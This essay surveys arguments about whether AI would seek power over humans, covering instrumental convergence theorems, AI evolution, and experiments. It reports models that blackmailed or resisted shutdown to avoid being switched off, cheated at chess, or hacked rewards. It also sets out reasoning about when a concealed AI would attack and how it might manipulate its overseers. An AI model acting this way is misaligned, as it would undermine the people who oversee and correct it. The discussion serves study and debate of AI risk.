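| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

An AI that people are likely to leave running has a lot to lose, so it would need to be nearly sure of winning, but if it expected them to shut it down soon, it would try even with a small chance of success. An extremely patient AI would also accept poor odds. With a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, an attempt that uses up no resources is worth making at a chance of success of only about 1%, because the AI can expect roughly 100 more steps if it cooperates and thousands if it wins.

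The possibility of failure also gives the AI a reason to wait. Saklakov can ignore delay because the odds never improve in his model, though he acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if they did. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of success now and a 90% chance ten steps later, with γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and no losses from fighting. Attacking now is worth about 40 and never attacking about 50, but cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82. During those ten steps, it would look the same as an AI that never meant to attack.

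### What can be predicted without knowing the goal

All of this assumes that an AI has goals that human control would obstruct. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked how much one can predict about an agent whose desires are random. According to Clark, Gallow found that such an agent leans towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later, though neither is guaranteed. Gallow thinks we should not give better than even odds that it will act to promote its own survival.

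That seems to conflict with the three-in-four figure from the two-door example. The figure comes from counting shutdown as one end state and everything else as three. But an AI's goals might concern the outside world, which could carry on in many different ways after the AI was shut down. The AI would then have reason to seek survival only if it could steer that world better by staying in it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a reason to think a capable agent could seek power without any hostility. He defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that is destroyed is left with one lottery, while one that survives could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and usually has others to choose from. The match may not be exact, because people may react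 differently to an idle machine and a deleted one, but the argument at least supports a tendency towards survival.

Tarsney proves that if one option offers every lottery (a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities) that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Gallow has warned that on some definitions of power, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary, but they apply to agents whose goals nobody knows.

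They rarely apply to real choices, however, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first option, because it makes success certain, while the second gives only a five in six chance. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one in two chance instead of one in three. So we can't tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

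The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome, or something close to it. Such power would serve nearly every goal better than a weaker position would. Tarsney thinks most agents would be tempted to seek it unless doing so had very serious drawbacks or their prospects without it were already very good. In a world with many strong parties, where even the strongest can't hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous, he expects us to learn relatively little from instrumental convergence. So his exception depends partly on the AI's chance of success, as Δ does once a takeover can fail.

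Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. If friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the order and nobody has lost any. One party's gain in power reduces another's when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Misaligned AI and humans would probably be in that position, but Tarsney leaves the question of when an agent would have reason to disempower others to future work.

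How reassuring these limits are depends on the stakes. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". The biases Gallow describes could also be enough for concern if many developers build many agents and a single successful seizure of power is irreversible.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe runs together three claims:

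- **Goal realization:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want some money or influence, few would do great harm to get it, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. So even if power would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would sacrifice everything else for it.

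This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe directly from the usefulness of power. It has less force against an AI that is indifferent in the strict sense, because such an AI has none of the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. If it wanted power, only the effort and risk involved would keep it from taking it. The dispute is then about whether developers are likely to build an AI like that.

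Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely. Even an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to be much more misaligned. It might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. He doubts that training will go that badly wrong. In one known failure, a very simple agent trained to open chests in a game learned to value collecting keys and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests, which was far from catastrophic.

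Thorstad also tested one of Russell's examples, in which a superintelligent AI is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. He put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, and it refused on moral grounds. He concludes that language models understand people too well to take instructions so literally.

The refusal shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do under pressure. Clark cites experiments in which models in simulated companies resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. Thorstad's point about understanding makes the crudest stories about literal-minded machines less plausible, but an AI can understand what people value without giving it any weight, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows.

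Thorstad's objections to the theorems are stronger. One is that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent could seek power in their sense to save whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans might close off some of an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

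Another objection uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states and the room on the right still has three exits, the same counting as before implies that about 91% of random agents (30 out of 33) would choose to spend eternity in Dreamland. That would give developers an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much like being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

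The three-in-four figure depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Omohundro's argument doesn't have this problem, because it starts from a particular goal. For example, a robot that wants to play chess can't do so in Dreamland, no matter how many states Dreamland is divided into.

Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffling an agent's rewards doesn't show how likely the resulting preferences are. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way, or that adding more possible crimes would make him more likely to commit one. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random, so forecasting an agent's behavior from a theorem about most reward functions also requires an account of which goals training tends to produce.

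### Human control as a cost

Clark's reply to Gallow considers goals one at a time. Suppose a goal requires an AI to keep running, with the goal unchanged, for some time. If people might intervene during that time, and an intervention would on average set the goal back, the AI expects to achieve less than if they never intervened. The expected loss is the probability that they intervene multiplied by the average setback when they do. Because this holds for each such goal, the argument doesn't depend on how goals are distributed or how many states count as shutdown.

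Clark admits that the conclusion follows almost by definition. It also applies only to what he calls a settled agent, one that sees no benefit in being corrected, either to learn about its goal or to catch its mistakes. And it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. Clark accepts that this falls short of a prediction, so Thorstad's doubts about a catastrophic pursuit of power largely stand.

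Clark says more than Saklakov about how an AI might act on the incentive. It could tolerate the risk of intervention, make itself indispensable, influence the people who oversee it, or remove them. In comparing these options, Clark allows for attempts that fail unnoticed and attempts that provoke a harsher response than the AI would otherwise have faced. He also includes what the AI would lose if people stopped supplying power, hardware and repairs. If that loss is greater than the loss the AI expects from human intervention, removing humanity is worse for it than tolerating the risk of intervention, even if removal takes no effort or resources and is certain to work.

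In Saklakov's example, an AI would expect a total reward of 100 if it faced no risk of shutdown, and the risk reduces this to about 50. The AI would therefore have a reason to get rid of humans only if it would lose less than about half of its future reward without their support. If it would lose a tenth, for example, it would have a reason to get rid of them, provided it was confident of winning.

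The most original part of Clark's paper is about AI that cares for people. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by destroying humanity, but it might achieve more of it if the people who can overrule it never did. He estimates that leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 people in all, or 2.5 of every million people. If the AI counts everyone's welfare equally, and manipulating the overseers harms only them, the harm is at most a few millionths of the total, and almost any real gain to everyone else would outweigh it.

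This argument fails if unaccountable rule harms everyone who lives under it, or if the AI treats people's right to overrule it as something it must not violate. Clark concedes both points, but he still gives a reason why goodwill alone might not stop an AI from taking control. Butler's kindly machines would fit his description well.

Clark also tested whether AI models can work out this reasoning on their own. He gave eight leading models the premises in neutral language, with no scenario, and asked what followed. In the first trial, none met his main criterion, which required a remark the models had no reason to make. He then revised the premises and the scoring and asked each model ten times. Six of the eight reached the full conclusion in most of their answers, including that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. The experiment measures whether models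 can follow an argument, and Clark says it shows nothing about their own goals.

The incentive can reverse if the AI is unsure of its goal. Clark cites the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, in which an AI treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would have been a mistake. Such an AI has a reason to keep the switch working if it is uncertain to the right degree and the person is reasonably rational. This is the idea behind Russell's proposal to build machines that are unsure what people want.

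An AI that is sure of its goal could also value oversight if it expected people to catch its errors. Clark warns that this protection would weaken over time, because a more competent AI would make fewer errors.

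## Whether AI would have a drive to dominate

An AI could have a reason to seek power without wanting power for its own sake. But many critics of the second species argument think it depends on AI craving dominance. They suspect that people who fear AI imagine it with a craving that humans evolved and a machine need not share.

### The objection from human evolution

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that pessimists about AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and this ability doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to beat rivals and gather resources because both are products of natural selection, which is a competitive process. Pinker sees no reason to expect other intelligent systems to combine the two.

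The science writer Michael Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes an earlier version of the argument from Pinker, who complained that stories of AI doom project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

Yann LeCun supports the same conclusion. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchical groups and have a drive to dominate. Orangutans are very intelligent but mostly solitary, and LeCun says they lack this drive, although males do fight over mates. Among people, the smartest are seldom in charge. Politicians and business leaders often employ staff smarter than themselves, most of whom don't want the leader's job. LeCun expects people to design AI to be like such an employee, so that humans would still set the agenda. He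 and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others.

Pinker's argument is a good objection to any story in which AI hates humans or enjoys ruling them, but it does much less to rule out harm from indifference. His premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that an intelligent machine need not want to rule people, but also that it need not care about them and so could do great harm without feeling anything.

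Pinker rejects this version too. In one of his examples, an AI assigned to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it to consider the residents. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that is brilliant but misunderstands a simple request. His confidence in the engineers is reasonable only if their tests can detect the problem. His point about the AI conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation, because an AI could understand what the residents wanted without caring about it.

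LeCun's example leaves out some reasons clever staff obey. They share many of their leader's values, and none could overpower everyone who would defend the leader's authority. Even so, subordinates sometimes seize power. LeCun also assumes that developers will know how to give an AI the temperament of a contented employee. That is a prediction about alignment that doesn't follow from AI's lack of an evolutionary past.

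In *Apocalypse AI*, Shermer also offers as reassurance the quoted view that an AI which wanted anything would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from humans, and his own observation that every past prediction of apocalypse has failed. But punishment deters only an agent that humans are strong enough to punish, and the gorilla problem puts that strength in doubt. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of failed predictions would look the same however great the danger was.

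### Natural selection without biology

If the desire to dominate comes from natural selection, it matters whether AIs will undergo natural selection too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they will. He started from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to inherit what made their parents successful. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI systems differ from one another, and companies copy the ones that do well and abandon the rest.

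Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and to supervise them less and less. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous agent will tend to do better and spread. Agents that deceive people, gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off will tend to spread for the same reason. Hendrycks calls these traits selfish because they help an AI propagate at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. Animals evolve altruism mainly towards relatives or towards others who return the favour, and he doubts that either condition would hold between humans and far more capable AIs.

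Instrumental convergence requires an AI capable enough to see that power would be useful, but selection could spread a habit of seeking power through a population of AIs even if none of them understood why it worked.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces", a framework that compares evolving populations along several dimensions. Typical cases of natural selection are at one extreme. In these cases, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, changes are small and undirected, and nobody chooses which variants survive. AI is some way from this extreme because developers borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and can redesign a system from scratch. Above all, people with foresight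 decide which systems to build, release and copy.

| Population | Where new variants come from | Who decides which ones multiply | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Nobody | Traits that leave more offspring |
| Dogs under human control | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Breeders | Traits that breeders want, and others linked to them |
| Commercial AI | Design, training, and trial and error | Developers, customers and regulators | Traits that these people reward, and others linked to them |
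| AI that copies itself unsupervised | Copying errors, or changes the AI makes | Nobody, or the AI | Traits that leave more copies, or those the AI chooses |

Dogs show how much the third column matters. Breeders have selected many of them for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop those dogs from breeding. This process satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it favours the opposite of dominance. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In their view, he shows that AI will undergo selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but his conclusion requires the blind selection that operates in the wild.

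This criticism is right, but it doesn't show that AI will be docile. Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that humans control reproduction, and they warn readers not to equate the word with "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

Hendrycks would also reply that competition forces developers to select for traits they don't like. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite competition. Airlines lose customers when they seem careless, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand its workings far less well. Another difference is that airline passengers share the danger of a crash, so they have good reason to prefer a safe airline,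 but a company whose AI deceives other people may profit from the deception.

### Selection in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what competition does when no agent is trying to win. Over 25 rounds, they gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives along with each task.

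Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and the researchers replaced it with a new one. A language model wrote the new agent's instructions by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and had no information about how the market paid them.

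In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other version, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent using the initial average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. Average use fell to 160 tokens by the final round.

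Accuracy in that market fell to 10%, although the rules didn't reward mistakes. The model calculates much better when it writes out its working, but selection had favoured instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewriting the instructions can't explain the collapse.

This was domesticated evolution by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because humans set all the rules. It still produced a trait nobody wanted, because that trait was linked to one the market rewarded. So human control over selection doesn't guarantee that people get what they intend. But the agents only became terse and bad at arithmetic, which is far from wanting to dominate anyone. Customers who checked the answers would also have stopped paying.

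Pilgrim and colleagues also cite an experiment closer to what Hendrycks fears. Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents developed ways of misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts.

### Breeding AI and letting it go feral

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in an ecosystem, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

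One of their examples is Tierra, which Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes as a digital soup of programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off those parasites. Nobody had designed these programs to exploit each other, and none of them was intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes a similar point about rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could therefore become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The authors expect any efficient self-replicating system to eventually divert resources that people need.

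Both sides accept that blind evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how safe breeding is. Müller and his co-authors point out that farmers selected animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does affect control. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades and now far surpass the best grandmasters, yet are no harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, and its model of the world contains no people or off switches, whereas an agent that manages a company's computers needs a model that includes both.

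*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if 10,000 independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, and managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But a dog that turned out badly could do only local damage, and no dog could work out what its breeder was testing for and behave accordingly. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI which understood the selection process would hide its selfishness. They object that this explanation is close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide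 anything. It would be circular if selection were the only possible source of selfish aims. But they set aside instrumental convergence, and an AI with any misaligned goal could have a reason to hide it from people who would change it.

The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and his co-authors think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose differing tastes led them to select for different traits. He adds that if criminals breed an AI for fraud, the bad intentions are theirs. He is right that the motive is the criminals', but with more breeders, more people could lose control of an AI they breed or release it on purpose.

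Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that AIs could go feral, as a domesticated population does when it regains control of its reproduction. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could take over. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect AIs that sought dominance and aggressively resisted attempts to switch them off, which could pose "a grave danger to human societies". Boudry thinks some AIs probably will go feral one day, through accident or malice, and he agrees with Müller and his co-authors that self-replicating agents should probably be illegal.

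Feral AI might be very hard to get rid of. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that one in a million copies of a program can evade a scan that deletes 99.9% of the others. Suppose also that their own copies inherit this ability and that the population recovers after each scan. The first scan raises the evaders' share to about one in a thousand, the second to about half, and the third to about 99.9%.

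Boudry accepts this logic but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote he makes an exception for humans, who exterminated several of the largest ice age animals, but the second species argument depends on that exception. He replies that those animals were "large and dumb" and faced a uniquely intelligent species, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones. This reply, like Franzen's hope that humans could fight back with AIs of their own, requires the tame AIs to be powerful enough and to remain loyal.

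Researchers disagree about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Müller and his co-authors see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that produces and tests modified versions of itself, as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

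AI that escaped human control might not evolve blindly either. Boudry and Friederich suggest that self-improving AIs would plan their own development. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies this possibility, in which AIs' traits depend on how well earlier AIs design and propagate their descendants. Such AIs would have less need for the random mutations that drive biological evolution. But humans would no longer choose which traits to pass on, and an AI designing its successor would have a reason to give it the same goals, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

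### Motives from human writing and from training

Boudry claims that a desire for dominance has to be "programmed directly" or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. Modern AI could instead acquire one from its training data. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, a good deal of which is about ambition, revenge and intrigue. Evolution gave humans these motives, and a model could learn to reproduce them without having evolved.

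Boudry regards the result as imitation. A model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI might say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In his later essay, he argues that real deception serves the deceiver's interests. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't intend anything, but its genes spread if the trick works. He says a deployed language model has nothing comparable at stake.

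The distinction matters less once a model can act. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account can send the same messages and move the same money whether it is playing a villain or means it. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. The distinction still affects how far the behaviour would spread, because a role may end when the setting changes, while a drive would persist across tasks.

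Imitating people also doesn't favour dominance in particular. People have written a great deal about kindness, loyalty and why murder is wrong, so a model could learn the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. But some people want to hurt or humiliate others for its own sake, and an AI that learned this from them would have hostile intent in the full sense, which neither instrumental convergence nor a badly specified goal would give it.

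Later stages of training reward a model for success, and this could also produce a desire for power. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". These stages of training don't reward survival as such, but they strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the developers would have forbidden had they thought of it.

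A developer might train agents to run simulated companies and score them on their profits after a simulated year. Agents that hoard capital, shut out competitors and keep managers from interfering might score highest, and training would then reinforce those habits. An agent could come to value control for its own sake, much as the game-playing agent in Thorstad's example came to value the keys it needed for opening chests. People may have evolved to like status in a similar way, because status helped their ancestors reproduce.

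This story is hypothetical, and a developer who noticed the habits could penalise them. But there is some evidence that competitive training has unwanted effects. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by El and Zou, who trained models to compete for an audience's approval and found that the models also behaved more harmfully. Models also engage in reward hacking, earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage.

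Boudry argues that deception reduces an AI's fitness because laboratories retrain models that deceive people. Retraining works against deception that laboratories can detect, but it may leave in place or even favour any deception they miss, just as an imperfect scan favours programs that evade it.

Boudry also contrasts evolved creatures, whose drives persist in every context and include a deep impulse towards self-preservation, with machines, which have narrow targets that people program into them. Trained agents don't clearly belong to either group, because nobody writes their goals into the code and developers have to infer from behaviour what training has taught them. Boudry adds that a language model does nothing until someone asks it to. But people now ask for a great deal. One engineer, for example, had Claude spend 11 days rewriting the Bun program. An agent on such a task has time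 to run into obstacles, which may include people.

### How much human design changes the comparison

Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution is a serious point against the gorilla comparison, because people choose an AI's training data and rewards and decide which models to release. One species can shape another to be useful and mostly friendly even without knowing how inheritance works, as people did with dogs.

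Developers have a lot of influence, but its value depends on how precisely they can use it, and they can't reliably predict its effects. Pilgrim and colleagues had complete control over their market and still bred agents that got nine answers in ten wrong. They also cite a finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned in many other ways.

Dog breeders had the same problem, but they had thousands of years to correct their mistakes. If a litter turned out badly, they could breed from other dogs instead. AI developers can retrain or delete a model that turns out badly, but only if they notice in time and the model can't stop them.

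## What current AI systems have done

In tests, some AI models have tried to stop people from switching them off. How this bears on the second species argument depends on why they did it. There are at least five possible explanations: hostility towards humans, self-preservation as a means to another goal, excessive persistence at a task, a habit, learned in training, of gaming rewards, and role-play prompted by the test itself.

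These explanations predict different behavior. A hostile AI would harm people even when it gained nothing. An AI that valued survival as a means to its goals would resist shutdown whenever it expected to have more to do. An AI that was merely persistent at its task would let people turn it off once it had finished, or once they made clear that stopping mattered more. If the AI is gaming its reward, its behavior should depend on what the grader checks, and if it is role-playing, its behavior should change with the story.

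### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models acting on their own pursue aims that conflict with their instructions. The researchers gave Claude 4 a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown (Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

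Other companies' models also resorted to blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version of the test, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called this version "extremely contrived".

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace Claude's blackmail largely to a gap in its training. Anthropic had taught Claude 4 to behave well mostly in ordinary chats, and hardly at all in tasks where it could act by itself. They think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story usually does. Self-preservation, the apparent motive, would also explain the blackmail without any hostility toward the victim.

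Two results suggest that role-play explains the blackmail better than a settled wish to survive does. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on invented documents about good conduct, including stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A settled wish to survive should not depend much on the AI's name in a scenario or on training on more fiction.

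According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this test, meaning it never blackmails anyone. Haiku 4.5's score proves little, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

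Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of fixing the problem. Showing a model thousands of examples of the right choice reduced misconduct across three tests only slightly, from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma, also reduced it to about 3%. Because those conversations look nothing like the tests, that improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

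Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether 13 leading models would resist being shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

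Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment had 1,000 trials of each version and used a stricter measure, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Partway through the task, that its next request would shut it down | 7% |
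| The same, with advance warning that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that they would wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%. But a model that wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted both when the researchers threatened to wipe it and after it had finished its work. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests some confusion about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This question came up in a third of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply in the first version.

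A commenter on the post objected that instrumental convergence would lead us to expect these results. The commenter argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would keep them from finishing, and complied only because they gave more weight to a clear instruction. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut, the commenter added. One of the researchers answered that the reasoning concerned a single task and wasn't evidence of a general tendency to seek survival. The commenter expected that tendency to follow once a model thought harder and noticed that survival helps with many tasks.

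The commenter has a point that when a model must stay on to finish a task, persisting at the task is the same as preserving itself as a means to finish it. But the strength of the motive also matters, and a sentence or two was enough to override it in these models.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Critics at the UK's AI Security Institute think much of this research repeats an old mistake. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, took this as evidence that she could compose phrases.

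The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. When he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange, with almost no grammar. Nobody had asked how often impressive combinations would occur by chance.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser, and the prompts aren't public.

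Another fault is the lack of proper comparisons. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning about models hiding their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although they might just have been bad moves. The critics accept the chess study's main result for o3, which tried to rewrite the board positions in 74% of games.

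They also think that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two. They think a model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting down is doing much the same thing. They also argue that playing a blackmailer doesn't reveal a model's own desires, any more than playing a gangster reveals an actor's.

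This criticism applies directly to the blackmail experiment, whose designers acknowledged that the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Google DeepMind's later results support the comparison with desserts. But the analogy with apes offers limited comfort. Terrace largely settled whether Nim had language by showing that Nim was repeating his trainers' prompts, whereas showing that a model was playing a part doesn't establish how often ordinary work will lead it to play that part again. Summerfield and colleagues want experiments that could distinguish scheming from more mundane explanations, and they don't claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems.

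### Newer models and better controls

Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, also worked on a successor, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). It tested models from six companies in several new simulations, usually with 20 runs per model. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates aren't a fair way to rank the models.

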